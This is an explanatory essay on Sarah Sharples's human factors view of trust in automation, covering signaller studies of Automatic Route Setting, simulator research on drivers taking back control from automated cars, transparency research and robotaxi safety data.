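# Sarah Sharples on human factors and trust in autonomous systems

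## What does Sarah Sharples say trust in automation depends on?

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people perceive, think and act when they work with technology, and the design of systems to suit them. Trust in automation is one of its long-running problems. Automation means using a machine to do all or part of a task that a person used to do. The people who work with it can rarely check everything it does. They miss its failures if they rely on it too much and lose its benefits if they rely on it too little.

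Sarah Sharples, a British specialist in this field, was professor of human factors at the University of Nottingham and, in 2015–16, president of the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors. From 2021 she was chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport, on secondment from Nottingham, according to the University of Manchester's *New Vice-President and Dean appointed* (2025). Accounts differ on when that job ended, probably because it overlapped with her next one. She became a vice-president at Manchester and dean of its Faculty of Science and Engineering on 22 September 2025, according to the university's *Getting to know Sarah Sharples, Vice-President and Dean of FSE* (2025). The government notice *Professor Sarah Sharples appointed to the Council for Science and Technology* (2026) gives October 2025 as the end of the advisory post.

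Sharples has published no single theory of trust, so this outline of her view draws on lectures, articles, evidence to Parliament and co-authored papers. She thinks people rely on a machine to the right degree when they understand it, and that their understanding depends heavily on how its designers built it.

### Fallible and brilliant

Sharples tells her students that "humans are fallible but humans are brilliant". She repeated the line in November 2016, in evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) inquiry, where she used "brilliant" to refer to people's talent for adapting to new technology. Five years later, in *Fallibility and Brilliance*, an article for the air traffic safety magazine *HindSight*, she wrote that her profession's task is to limit the damage from fallibility and get the most out of brilliance. She added that the idea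 "applies equally well to technology", so the design has to allow for failures by both people and machines.

In December 2024, Sharples used two air accidents to explain the principle in her Thomas Hawksley lecture at the Institution of Mechanical Engineers in London. Joseph Flaig describes the lecture in *Automation for a safer world*.

The first accident was at Kegworth in Leicestershire. On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737 was climbing out of Heathrow for Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The aircraft shook and smoke reached the flight deck. The pilots concluded that the right engine had failed, throttled it back and later shut it down. According to the FAA's history of the accident, *British Midland Flight 92, G-OBME*, the vibration stopped as soon as they reduced thrust on the working engine, so they seemed to have fixed the problem. The aircraft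 crashed while attempting an emergency landing at East Midlands Airport, and 47 people died. Flaig lists some of the reasons later analysis found for the pilots' confidence: the cockpit's design, the number of alarms and interruptions, and their own understanding of how the aircraft worked.

The second was the Airbus A320 that Chesley Sullenberger and Jeffrey Skiles put down on the Hudson River in January 2009. Both engines had lost almost all their thrust after hitting birds about two minutes after take-off. According to *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*, by the American accident investigator, the NTSB, all 150 passengers and five crew got out, five of them with serious injuries. The NTSB judged that ditching in the river had given the best chance of survival. It also found that the captain had struggled to hold his intended airspeed on the final approach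 because he had too much to do at once.

"Both the Kegworth pilots and Sully thought they were doing the right thing," Sharples told her audience. Both crews were experienced and took their responsibility seriously. The comparison is limited, because the Hudson pilots knew what had happened and had to decide how to respond, while the Kegworth pilots had to work out what had happened from misleading cues. It can't show that a better cockpit would have saved the 737, but it does make it hard to believe that skilled and conscientious people are enough on their own.

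### The terms she relies on

Most of Sharples's vocabulary is standard in her field. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot fully check. For example, a driver who follows a satnav's directions on an unfamiliar road at night is trusting it. Lee and See's widely used 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defined trust slightly differently, as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. They distinguished this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour, because a person can have one without the other. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it because they don't have time to switch it on.

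Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do in the circumstances. A driver with calibrated trust follows the satnav along the motorway but ignores it at a road that closed yesterday. Trust can be too high or too low. Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of undertrust, which they call distrust, is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' value. So raising trust is not a sensible aim in itself.

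Workload is the mental and physical demand a task places on a person. Sharples told the House of Lords committee that performance can suffer when demand is too low as well as when it is too high, and that the best level is difficult to identify. Most drivers have experienced both, for example on an empty motorway at three in the morning and at a crowded roundabout in heavy rain.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. For example, a driver sees a ball roll into the road, realises that children are playing nearby, and expects one to run out after it.

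A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to predict its behaviour. Sharples gave the House of Lords committee the example of the choke in her first car, the hand control for starting a cold engine. Using it gave a driver some idea of how fuel reached the engine. She said drivers are becoming "more and more removed" from that kind of understanding.

Transparency is how far a system shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A lift with a floor number and an arrow shows passengers what it is doing and what it will do next, but not why it has stopped at a particular floor.

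Someone is out of the loop when they have lost track of what an automated system is doing, or have lost the skill to take over from it. Drivers following turn-by-turn directions can find themselves in this state when their phone dies halfway through the trip.

Sharples freely used the word "autonomous" about cars in 2016, but Natasha Merat of the University of Leeds, a witness in the same session of the House of Lords committee, preferred "automated". Merat argued that "autonomous" suggests the system has control, although drivers of the cars then on sale still had to supervise them.

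### Fitts's list

Sharples's view draws on two older pieces of work. The first is a list from a 1951 report on air traffic control, which the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues. They wanted a general answer to how work should be divided between people and machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints all eleven entries.

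Six of them favour people, who were better at

- detecting very faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns in light or sound
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant
- reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule
- exercising judgment.

The other five favour the machines of the day, which were better at

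- responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- repetitive, routine tasks
- holding information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, including calculation
- doing many different things at once.

Read literally, the list is a rule for automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the person. De Winter and Dodou defend it as a fair approximation of how people decide what to automate, and they point out that Fitts and his colleagues were careful. In the 1951 report, the group warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do.

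Sharples's examples in *Fallibility and Brilliance* are a fairly good test of the list. Machines do most of the work of making mirrored metal products, but an expert still does the polishing because it takes touch and constant small changes of pressure. In cancer screening, computer vision now helps people read scans faster, so machines have begun to take on pattern perception, which the list assigns to humans. On the railway, software sets most routes from the timetable and the operator takes active control during disruption, much as one would expect from the list's entry on improvising.

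Sharples is interested in the problems that remain even when the division of tasks between people and machines looks sensible. The polisher has a lonely job among machines, and the factory has to worry about who will take over the job. Hospitals have to settle who is accountable for decisions about scans and how staff will stay familiar with reading them. Railway operators often override the automatic route setting, partly to improve performance and partly because they like to stay involved. Fitts's list doesn't cover these issues. Sharples concludes that digital technology very often changes a person's job without removing the person.

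De Winter and Dodou describe how Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the list outright in 2002. Dekker and Woods argued that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because automating a task gives the person still involved new strengths and weaknesses. Sharples agrees with the substance of their argument, but she keeps the list as a starting point.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The second piece of work is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper that Sharples recommended to the Lords. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote it mainly about industrial process plants. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected.

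She argues that the designer sees the operator as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. But the designer also makes errors, which can be a major source of trouble in operation. The operator is left with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. Typically, the operator must still watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

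Taking over is hard because skill fades without use. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. After a long spell of watching, the expert may have become a novice again. Yet the operator has to take manual control just when something is wrong, which takes more skill than usual. The operator also needs time to build a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

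Bainbridge wrote, citing experiments on vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace human monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which is an early argument for transparency. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

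The irony Sharples singled out for the House of Lords committee is that carmakers ask a person to monitor technology that, at least in theory, works at a finer resolution and a higher speed than human senses. She adapted this from Bainbridge, who had made the point about decisions. Bainbridge argued that a computer weighs more factors, more quickly, than an operator can follow, so nobody can check in real time that it is applying its rules correctly. The operator can at most judge whether the outcome is acceptable. It seems a driver could do this too. They can't check a sensor reading, but they can see that the car is heading for a cyclist, provided they are looking and have time to act.

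In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to her own discipline. They argue that the main remedies of human factors engineering (training, procedures, design and automation) can also enlarge the problem they were meant to solve. This is awkward for Sharples, who puts so much weight on design.

### From design to stepping in

In her account, a system's design affects how well people understand it, which affects how they rely on it, and in turn whether they can step in. Take a car that steers itself between lane markings. If the display shows that the markings are getting faint, the driver can tell that the system is near its limit, watches more closely, and is ready to take over when it stops steering. Without that information, a driver who is reading email has no reason to stop.

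Sharples told the House of Lords committee that the interface should communicate how the technology works. She also suggested that a driving test might examine how well people understand a vehicle's behaviour as well as how well they control it.

She states the second link only in part. "Our mental model of how the vehicle works affects our behaviour," she said in the same session, which covers reliance without naming it. The word "trust" does not appear in her *HindSight* article or in Flaig's report of her lecture. The claim that understanding goes with trust is an inference from the studies of railway signallers she wrote with colleagues, and the term "calibrated trust" comes from Lee and See. But she also told the House of Lords committee that drivers in a colleague's simulator study very quickly began to trust a self-driving mode, which suggests that familiarity can produce trust without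 much understanding. If so, understanding matters less for whether people trust a machine than for whether they trust it in the right circumstances.

The third link also comes from Sharples, and it makes the chain circular. In the 2024 lecture, as Flaig reports, she argued that when technology replaces people, they can lose their skills and their grasp of how the complete system works, and so be left out of the loop. People who rely heavily on a system therefore come to understand it less, which makes their next decision about relying on it worse. She complained that organisations that bring in technology to do a job faster or more accurately than a person could often still ask a person to take responsibility for what it produces.

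## What did her studies of railway signallers find about trust and workload?

Most of the evidence behind Sharples's view that trust in automation is associated with understanding it comes from British railway signalling centres. Nora Balfe reported the fieldwork in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (2010), a Nottingham doctoral thesis that Sharples and John Wilson supervised. The three later published the main studies together. Most earlier research on trust in automation had tested students on simulated machines, whereas Balfe studied signallers who were experts on a system they used every working day.

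### How Automatic Route Setting works

A signaller decides the route and order of trains through an area. The normal rules allow only one train at a time in each section of track. A safety system called the interlocking blocks any route that would conflict with another.

The more modern British signalling centres have used Automatic Route Setting (ARS) since the late 1980s. ARS uses the timetable to set a route for each train as it arrives. When late trains need the same piece of track, it applies rules to decide which goes first. The interlocking blocks unsafe routes whether ARS or the signaller requests them, so a poor choice by ARS will usually cause delay, not a collision.

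In normal running, ARS can handle every timetabled train while the signaller watches, but it doesn't show which route it will set next, so the signaller has to guess from experience. For example, a signaller may want a late express to go through a junction ahead of a stopping train. If they wait, ARS may send the stopping train first and hold up the express for miles, but if they step in, they may be doing something ARS was about to do anyway.

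A signaller who does step in can set the route by hand before ARS does. The signaller can also put a "reminder" on a signal, an on-screen marker that stops anyone, including ARS, from setting a route there. Reminders are safety devices, but signallers commonly use them to hold ARS back. They rarely switch ARS off altogether.

### Watching signallers at work

Balfe observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in York, Liverpool Street, Ashford and Tyneside. All were men with at least five years' experience of this kind of signalling. Three happened to be on duty twice, so she made 24 observations, each lasting 90 minutes in the late afternoon. Every five seconds she coded what the signaller was doing. The main categories were monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating and "quiet time", which covered anything unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper.

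She also used posture to distinguish active monitoring, in which signallers sat up to watch the screens, from passive monitoring, in which they sat back. On average, they spent 21% of their time monitoring actively, 27% monitoring passively, 9% intervening and 22% in quiet time. Quiet time ranged from 4% to 66% across signallers, and intervention from 1% to 19%. No signaller left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

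Signallers tended to monitor actively between interventions and passively during quiet periods. Balfe thought sitting back might be a sensible way to save effort, because signallers often intervened straight afterwards. That seems plausible, though posture is a rough guide to how much someone is taking in.

After each session the signaller rated 19 statements about ARS from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). All the signallers agreed that it performs well in normal running, with a mean score of 4.57, but the mean for disturbed conditions was 1.67. They were more confident that they understood how ARS works (4.10) than why it makes the decisions it does (3.10). "I trust ARS" scored 2.90, slightly below neutral. As a group, they had clear views about when ARS was useful, which is consistent with calibrated trust.

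To relate trust to behaviour, Balfe ranked signallers against others at the same workstation, so that working a busy stretch of railway wouldn't make someone seem prone to intervening. She excluded repeat visits and two disrupted sessions, leaving a sample of 19, then compared the high and low groups for each activity.

The signallers who intervened least reported more overall trust in ARS and a better understanding of how it works and why it makes its decisions. They were more likely to say they could rely on it to function as it should, and less likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups did not differ on any of the three statements about its competence. Signallers with the most quiet time found ARS easier to understand and had more confidence in decisions they were unsure about. The amount of monitoring made no difference to any of the answers.

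The competence result was unexpected, because laboratory studies had consistently found that reliability and competence influence trust most. In their 2018 journal article on the observations, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson proposed that understanding and feedback may matter more in real safety-critical systems. They reasoned that such systems have to be reliable before anyone installs them, so other factors may explain why some operators trust them more than others.

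### How far the trust result goes

In a laboratory, researchers can make a machine less reliable and see whether trust falls. Balfe's signallers all used the same system, so she could only find out what distinguished one signaller from another, not what would happen if ARS failed twice as often. Presumably trust would fall, and understanding would matter most among systems that are already reliable enough to use.

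The sample is also very small. Balfe's comparison of high and low interveners left out the middle group, so it involved only 13 people, in groups of five and eight. If she tested all 19 statements against three activities, about three of the 57 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. She reported nine that did, all in the direction she expected. This is encouraging, but a signaller who likes ARS will tend to agree with several favourable statements, so chance findings would come in clusters. None of the nine would pass a two-sided test at the 1% level.

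Even if the association is real, we don't know what explains it. Signallers who understand ARS may leave it alone because they know what it will do. Those who leave it alone may also learn how it works by seeing more of its decisions carried out, or a relaxed temperament may lead signallers both to intervene less and to give generous ratings. Signallers' tendency to intervene was also not entirely stable. One man observed twice at the same workstation intervened very differently on the two occasions, although trains ran smoothly both times.

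Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. People who trusted a machine more did not necessarily depend on it more. The signallers may be an exception because they had years to get used to ARS, but a sample of 13 is too small to confirm this.

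The most serious gap for Sharples's argument is that nobody checked whether the interventions were correct. A signaller who rarely intervenes may have judged ARS well or may be missing its mistakes. Two of the answers make the second possibility hard to dismiss. The low interveners agreed more strongly that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although ARS doesn't show which route it will set. They also agreed more strongly that ARS would cope even when they had no reason to expect it to, which is close to a definition of overtrust. The study is evidence that people who believe they understand a system tend to trust it more, but it can't show that their trust was calibrated, because it didn't test whether they were right about the system.

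Balfe, Sharples and Wilson warned that operators with more understanding of, and faith in, a system seemed more content to leave it unmonitored, which could lead to complacency. The evidence is mixed, since monitoring itself showed no relationship with trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that tracked where people looked. People looked at the automation less often when they trusted its performance, but trust in how it worked had no such association. If that holds outside the laboratory, trust that comes from understanding may be less likely to make people stop checking.

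### When a platform closes

In a second study, *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2015) examined workload. Six expert signallers from a large London signal box each completed three half-hour sessions on a training simulator, in an order that varied between signallers. In one session, ARS set the routes. In another, the signallers used "auto-routes", a simpler kind of automation that sends every arriving train along a fixed path until someone cancels it. In the third, they set every route by hand. Halfway through each session, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signaller had to send trains around it.

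The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes. The simulator scored their performance against the timetable as a percentage for the whole half hour.

| Level of automation | Mean workload before closure | Mean workload after closure | Rise | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (ARS) | 1.77 | 3.69 | 1.92 | 84.8 |
| Medium (auto-routes) | 3.31 | 4.37 | 1.06 | 81.8 |
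| Low (manual) | 4.40 | 5.52 | 1.12 | 75.2 |

ARS was the easiest way to work throughout. Signallers using it with a platform closed even reported a lower workload than when they set routes by hand on a normal day. But workload also rose most sharply with ARS, roughly doubling when the platform was closed.

Part of that jump reflects how little a signaller with ARS had been doing beforehand. Closing a platform creates much the same rerouting job for everyone, but a signaller working by hand was already setting routes, and his use of the trackerball, the device for selecting them, did not increase. The signaller with ARS also had to catch up with what was happening and keep ARS from sending trains to the closed platform. Signallers spent nearly 14 seconds on average placing reminders when they worked with ARS, against two or three seconds in the other sessions.

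The signallers' posture also changed. They did almost no passive monitoring when working by hand but a lot with ARS, until the platform closed and they sat up. Balfe and colleagues suggested that the jump in workload might reflect the mental effort of getting back into the task. This is a mild version of the problem Bainbridge described, in which the operator has to take over just when something has gone wrong.

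They also suggested that ARS could count as "clumsy automation", which reduces workload when there is already little to do and becomes a burden when there is a lot. Only the first half of that description really fits these results, because workload was still lowest with ARS after the closure. But its advantage over auto-routes shrank from about 1.5 points on the scale to 0.7, so the extra sophistication helped least when the signallers were busiest.

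Auto-routes, the middle level of automation, delivered about 70% of the improvement in performance that ARS offered over manual control, and two of the six signallers scored higher with auto-routes than with ARS. The difference between the two levels of automation was not statistically significant, but a sample of six is far too small to show that they are equally good. Auto-routes did less to reduce workload, giving about 40% of ARS's reduction before the closure and a little over 60% after it. Scores also varied much less between signallers with ARS, and a railway may value that consistency as much as a higher average.

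The experiment probably overstates how much ARS helps during disruption. The researchers chose a problem that involved few phone calls and no complicated rules, whereas real disruption often involves both and can last for hours. In earlier interviews, signallers said that ARS did not reduce their workload when trains were disrupted. The simulator also gave only one performance score per session, so nobody knows whether the jump in workload led to worse decisions. It could have, because *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* found that people with higher workload than the rest of the sample were less accurate when they returned to manual control from the lower degree of automation.

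### Newer evidence on understanding and transparency

Few studies have directly followed up this work in signalling centres. *Charting the landscape of rail human factors and automation* (2025) reviewed 65 studies published since 2000 and found that they used small samples and focused mainly on train drivers.

The closest recent comparison is a survey of Chinese subway dispatchers, who supervise trains through a largely automatic system. *Trust in the Automatic Train Supervision System* (2025) analysed 160 questionnaires from five cities. Dispatchers who found the interface more transparent trusted the system more, but knowing more about the system had no significant direct effect on trust. The paper contrasts this result with the British one and suggests that different methods may explain the discrepancy.

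The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the Chinese data, dispatchers who knew more tended to find the interface more transparent, so knowledge was indirectly associated with trust. The studies also measured different kinds of knowledge, and someone can know a system's hardware well without knowing what it will do next. Balfe asked whether signallers understood why ARS makes its decisions, while the dispatchers' knowledge score combined technical knowledge with how easily they could use the interface and whether its terms matched the operating rules.

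The dispatchers' answers about emergencies are more worrying for anyone who hopes to improve safety by building trust. Those who trusted the system more said they relied on it more in routine work, but trust had no significant direct effect on how much they said they relied on it in an emergency. Their reported reliance in emergencies depended more on their routine habits and on how much backup capacity they thought the system had.

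Outside the railway, there is reasonable evidence that transparency increases trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between an AI system's explainability and users' trust in it. But calibrated trust must fall when the machine is wrong, and this correlation doesn't show whether it does. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much of the research for still relying on a general rating of trust, which can't measure calibration unless researchers compare it with the system's actual capability.

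Studies of decisions are closer to what Sharples needs, but their results conflict. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that it improves performance on average. The type of transparency may account for some of the disagreement. In their own experiments, Pharmer and colleagues asked students to steer a ship to avoid a collision, with help from an imperfect adviser. Showing the adviser's confidence in each recommendation had no benefit. Students did better than those in an earlier study when the instructions explained which factors the adviser considered, including a simple rule about passing behind the other ship. Teaching people how a system works may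 therefore help, but the researchers had also added the rule to the adviser itself, which may explain some of the improvement.

An Australian research group has repeatedly tested transparency with a task in which people choose one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. An automated adviser recommends a vehicle but is sometimes wrong. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), showing more of the adviser's reasoning improved accuracy and reduced workload. Telling people to slow down and check whenever their trust was inappropriate did not improve accuracy. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that more transparency made people faster but no more accurate, although accuracy did improve with transparency when the researchers pooled their experiments to date. They also noted that transparency can make people more likely to agree with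 the adviser, whether or not it is right.

This last effect makes overall accuracy a poor test of calibration. Suppose an automated adviser is right 80% of the time, and a user accepts 75% of its good advice and rejects 60% of its bad advice. The user makes the right decision 72% of the time. If a more transparent display makes the user more agreeable, so that they accept 85% of the good advice but reject only 50% of the bad, their accuracy rises to 78% even though they catch fewer of the machine's mistakes. On a railway or in a hospital, catching those mistakes may be the main reason for having a person there.

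*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to an AI system's advice increased appropriate reliance (following good advice or overriding bad advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People did not become measurably worse at overriding bad advice. But the explanations affected people's willingness to follow the AI about equally whether it was right or wrong, so there was no evidence that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

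## Can drivers safely take back control from an automated car?

Railway signallers are professionals who use the same system every working day, but a motorist may have no training in a car's automation and only a few seconds to take over from it at 70 mph.

Engineers usually describe driving automation with a six-level scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers:

- Level 0: the person does all the driving.
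- Level 1: the car helps with either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the car controls both, but the driver must keep watching the road.
- Level 3: the car does all the driving in certain conditions. The driver can do something else but must take over when the car asks.
- Level 4: the car does all the driving in certain conditions and doesn't rely on a driver to take over there.
- Level 5: the car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

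Level 3 automation is the hard case because it lets drivers stop paying attention but still depends on them to take over. Someone can be halfway through an email when the car meets something it can't handle. Bainbridge described much the same problem in process plants, but the operators there had far more training than most drivers.

### What Sharples told the Lords

Sharples had already called in writing for much more work on handover, the passing of control between car and driver, when she appeared before the House of Lords Select Committee on Science and Technology in November 2016. She told the committee that researchers needed to understand how automating parts of a demanding task would affect drivers' workload, and with it their vigilance and ability to respond in an emergency. She wanted displays that keep drivers aware of the road while the car is driving and help them regain that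 awareness quickly when they take back control. Researchers at Southampton were working on one candidate, a "chatty" display.

She also worried that drivers' skills would fade. People might have to keep up their driving "almost artificially", she said, and even fully automated vehicles should allow for a driver having to take control. Her proposal for a driving test that covers how a vehicle behaves came partly from aviation, where pilots familiarise themselves with each model they fly. She didn't want a test with every new car, but thought a refresher might be useful for people who, like her, had passed long ago. Natasha Merat pointed out that each manufacturer's system switches on differently and works in different places. She wanted manufacturers to agree on standards. Unless they do, a general driving test could teach only broad principles.

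Lord Mair asked Sharples whether simulators were enough. She recommended using them alongside full-scale trials. Simulators let researchers study dangerous situations safely and are good at showing which of two designs works better, but only trials on real roads show how people behave when a technology becomes part of their surroundings.

### Five commutes in a simulator

Her main example was a small study that her Nottingham colleague Gary Burnett had run that summer. He asked people to come to a driving simulator every day for five days and treat each session as a 30-minute motorway commute. After two or three minutes they switched on a mode he had told them was fully autonomous. They read their emails, adjusted their seats to watch films and put on their reading glasses.

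On the fourth day, the car gave the drivers a few seconds to take over. They hadn't been watching the display that would alert them. They panicked a little, went straight for the steering wheel and accelerator, and had no time to take their glasses off. A designer who measured only how quickly people reach for the wheel could easily miss that problem.

Sharples admitted that the set-up was artificial, because Burnett had asked people to imagine that reading email at the wheel was acceptable. She concluded only that researchers had to find out how long a handover should take and what drivers need to know beforehand.

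*How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019) reported a larger version with 49 drivers, mostly university staff and postgraduates. *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* (Large, Burnett and colleagues) gave the detailed statistics. The drivers sat in an Audi TT with a curved screen around it and made the same half-hour commute on five consecutive days. For about 20 minutes of each trip, on a dual carriageway, the car drove itself at level 3. It normally gave a minute's warning before a handover, then an instruction to resume control with ten seconds left. On the fourth day, bad weather triggered an emergency handover, with an urgent alarm and only ten seconds' notice.

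Drivers trusted the car from the start, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7 on the first day. Trust generally rose during the week, and the emergency did not reduce it. The rise is slightly less certain than it sounds, because the daily differences the paper reports as significant are from Tuesday's ratings, not Monday's. Behaviour changed more clearly, with drivers looking at the road for about a third of the automated period on Monday but less than a fifth by Friday. Over 80% of them used their phones, and a few slept.

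Their steering was poor at first. After Monday's handover, the average driver drifted more than two metres left of the lane's centre within three seconds, and was still outside the lane after ten. On Tuesday and Wednesday, drivers took about eight seconds to get back inside. On Thursday and Friday, they stayed in their lane, although typically at least half a metre off centre.

Drivers steered most steadily on Thursday, the day of the emergency. Large and colleagues suspected that the alarm had made them more alert. Practice probably helped too, because Friday's steering was not significantly more variable than Thursday's. The emergency was fairly undemanding, with little traffic nearby and no need to change lanes, so it provides little evidence about whether these drivers could have avoided an obstacle.

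Ten seconds may also be too short a period to study. In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large reviewed earlier research and found emergency response times of 1.2 to 15 seconds. They also cited evidence that drivers can take 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a handover. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

The experiment offers some support for Sharples's faith in design. Half the drivers had a display showing the state of the car's sensors in green, amber or red. In the emergency, these drivers were about two seconds quicker to look at the road and get a hand on the wheel. But the sensors turned red at that moment, so the display may have worked as a second alarm rather than by keeping drivers in the loop.

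The researchers also varied the wording of the handover request. Of the drivers told to check for hazards before resuming control, 36% checked both side mirrors in the emergency. Of those told only to take control, 4% checked the left mirror and none checked the right. Telling drivers to check for hazards did not necessarily improve their driving immediately afterwards.

### Was the rising trust overtrust?

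The drivers' continued trust in the car after an emergency was partly a fair response to what they had seen, though it can look like complacency. The researchers had told them that the car might hand back control with appropriate notice, and it did so without any harm to them. It was reasonable for them to conclude that the car would warn them, and looking away at level 3 is acceptable if the car does this reliably.

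Their confidence in themselves is harder to defend. Burnett and colleagues found that, as the week went on, drivers increasingly spent the minute's warning taking their time to put their things away instead of preparing to drive. Their improving steering justified some of that confidence, but the average driver still left the lane on three of the five days.

A week is also very little experience. Five handovers without a crash are statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a crash rate as high as 45% per handover. And the drivers knew that the simulator couldn't hurt them. Because the car always gave a warning, researchers can't tell from the trust ratings whether drivers overtrusted it or had calibrated trust. To find out, they would have to give some drivers a car that warned them too late, or not at all, and see whether their trust fell to match.

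Some drivers have relied too much on automated cars on real roads. Banks and colleagues describe the death of a Tesla driver in Florida in May 2016, while he was using the company's partly automated Autopilot. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, although its display showed an instruction to keep them there. Neither he nor the automatic brakes reacted before the car hit a lorry crossing its path.

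### Training and passengers

Burnett's team next tested an approach similar to Sharples's idea of teaching drivers how an automated car behaves. Emily Shaw, who led the study, devised a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess and takeover". One group of experienced drivers learned it from a short narrated presentation, while the other read an operating manual.

*Driver training for future automated vehicles* (Road Safety Knowledge Centre, 2020) reports the results. During the handover, 90% of the trained drivers noticed a car following too closely, compared with 24% of those with the manual. After the takeover request, the trained group took 7.3 seconds on average to first look at the road, and the manual group took 21. The trained drivers kept glancing at their phones or books for 1.8 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for the manual group.

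*How Will Drivers and Passengers Interact in Future Automated Vehicles?* (Large, Harvey and Burnett, 2024) reports a study of only 25 people, so the gap in noticing the tailgater is roughly eight people if the groups were about equal. The effects are still large, but the benefits were immediate, and the training told people to do many of the things the researchers then measured. It would be more useful to know whether drivers still follow the routine after a year of hardly ever having to take control, which is the situation Sharples was worried about.

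For the 2024 study, Large and colleagues put 18 pairs of drivers and passengers in the simulator for three journeys. Some played cards or phone chess, or did crosswords together. On the first journey, some drivers were so absorbed that they asked for control too late and missed their exit.

Passengers both helped and distracted the drivers. They offered advice during handovers, looked out for the right junction and told off drivers who tried to sleep. Some pairs took turns to stay alert. Yet 9 of the 17 drivers felt that a passenger made little or no difference to what they did. Control of the car was generally poor in the ten seconds after a handover, and tended to get worse after the first two or three. It's hard to tell how much passengers contributed to this, because the drivers who travelled alone in 2019 used an older version of the simulator.

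### Cars that never hand back

Andy Graham, a transport consultant who gave evidence alongside Sharples in 2016, told the committee that the business case for highly automated cars depends on their never handing back control. He argued that otherwise they would be no use to anyone under 17, and not much use to older people who have given up driving or to anyone who wants a drink on the way home. He said that when something went wrong, his own car's engine management system fell back to a simpler way of working instead of handing control to him. He also complained that nobody knew whether handovers would happen regularly or once in a hundred years.

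The RAC Foundation, which paid for the later Nottingham studies, now takes a position close to his. Its director, Steve Gooding, wrote in the foreword to the 2024 report that automated driving should avoid leaving people with the split-second decisions that are too difficult for the technology.

Driverless taxis have since largely supported Graham's view. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, provides more than half a million rides a week in cars that never require a passenger to drive. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that, by the company's calculation, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles.

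An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, also found that Waymo vehicles crashed much less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

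Driverless cars have had more trouble on fast roads. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as it had once already that year after similar incidents in May. Waymo said the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

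Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles to show how safe such cars would be on a motorway. Graham told the Lords that there is about one death for every 600 million miles driven on British motorways. At that rate, we would expect about half a death if humans drove Waymo's entire 270 million miles. Waymo also only began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025.

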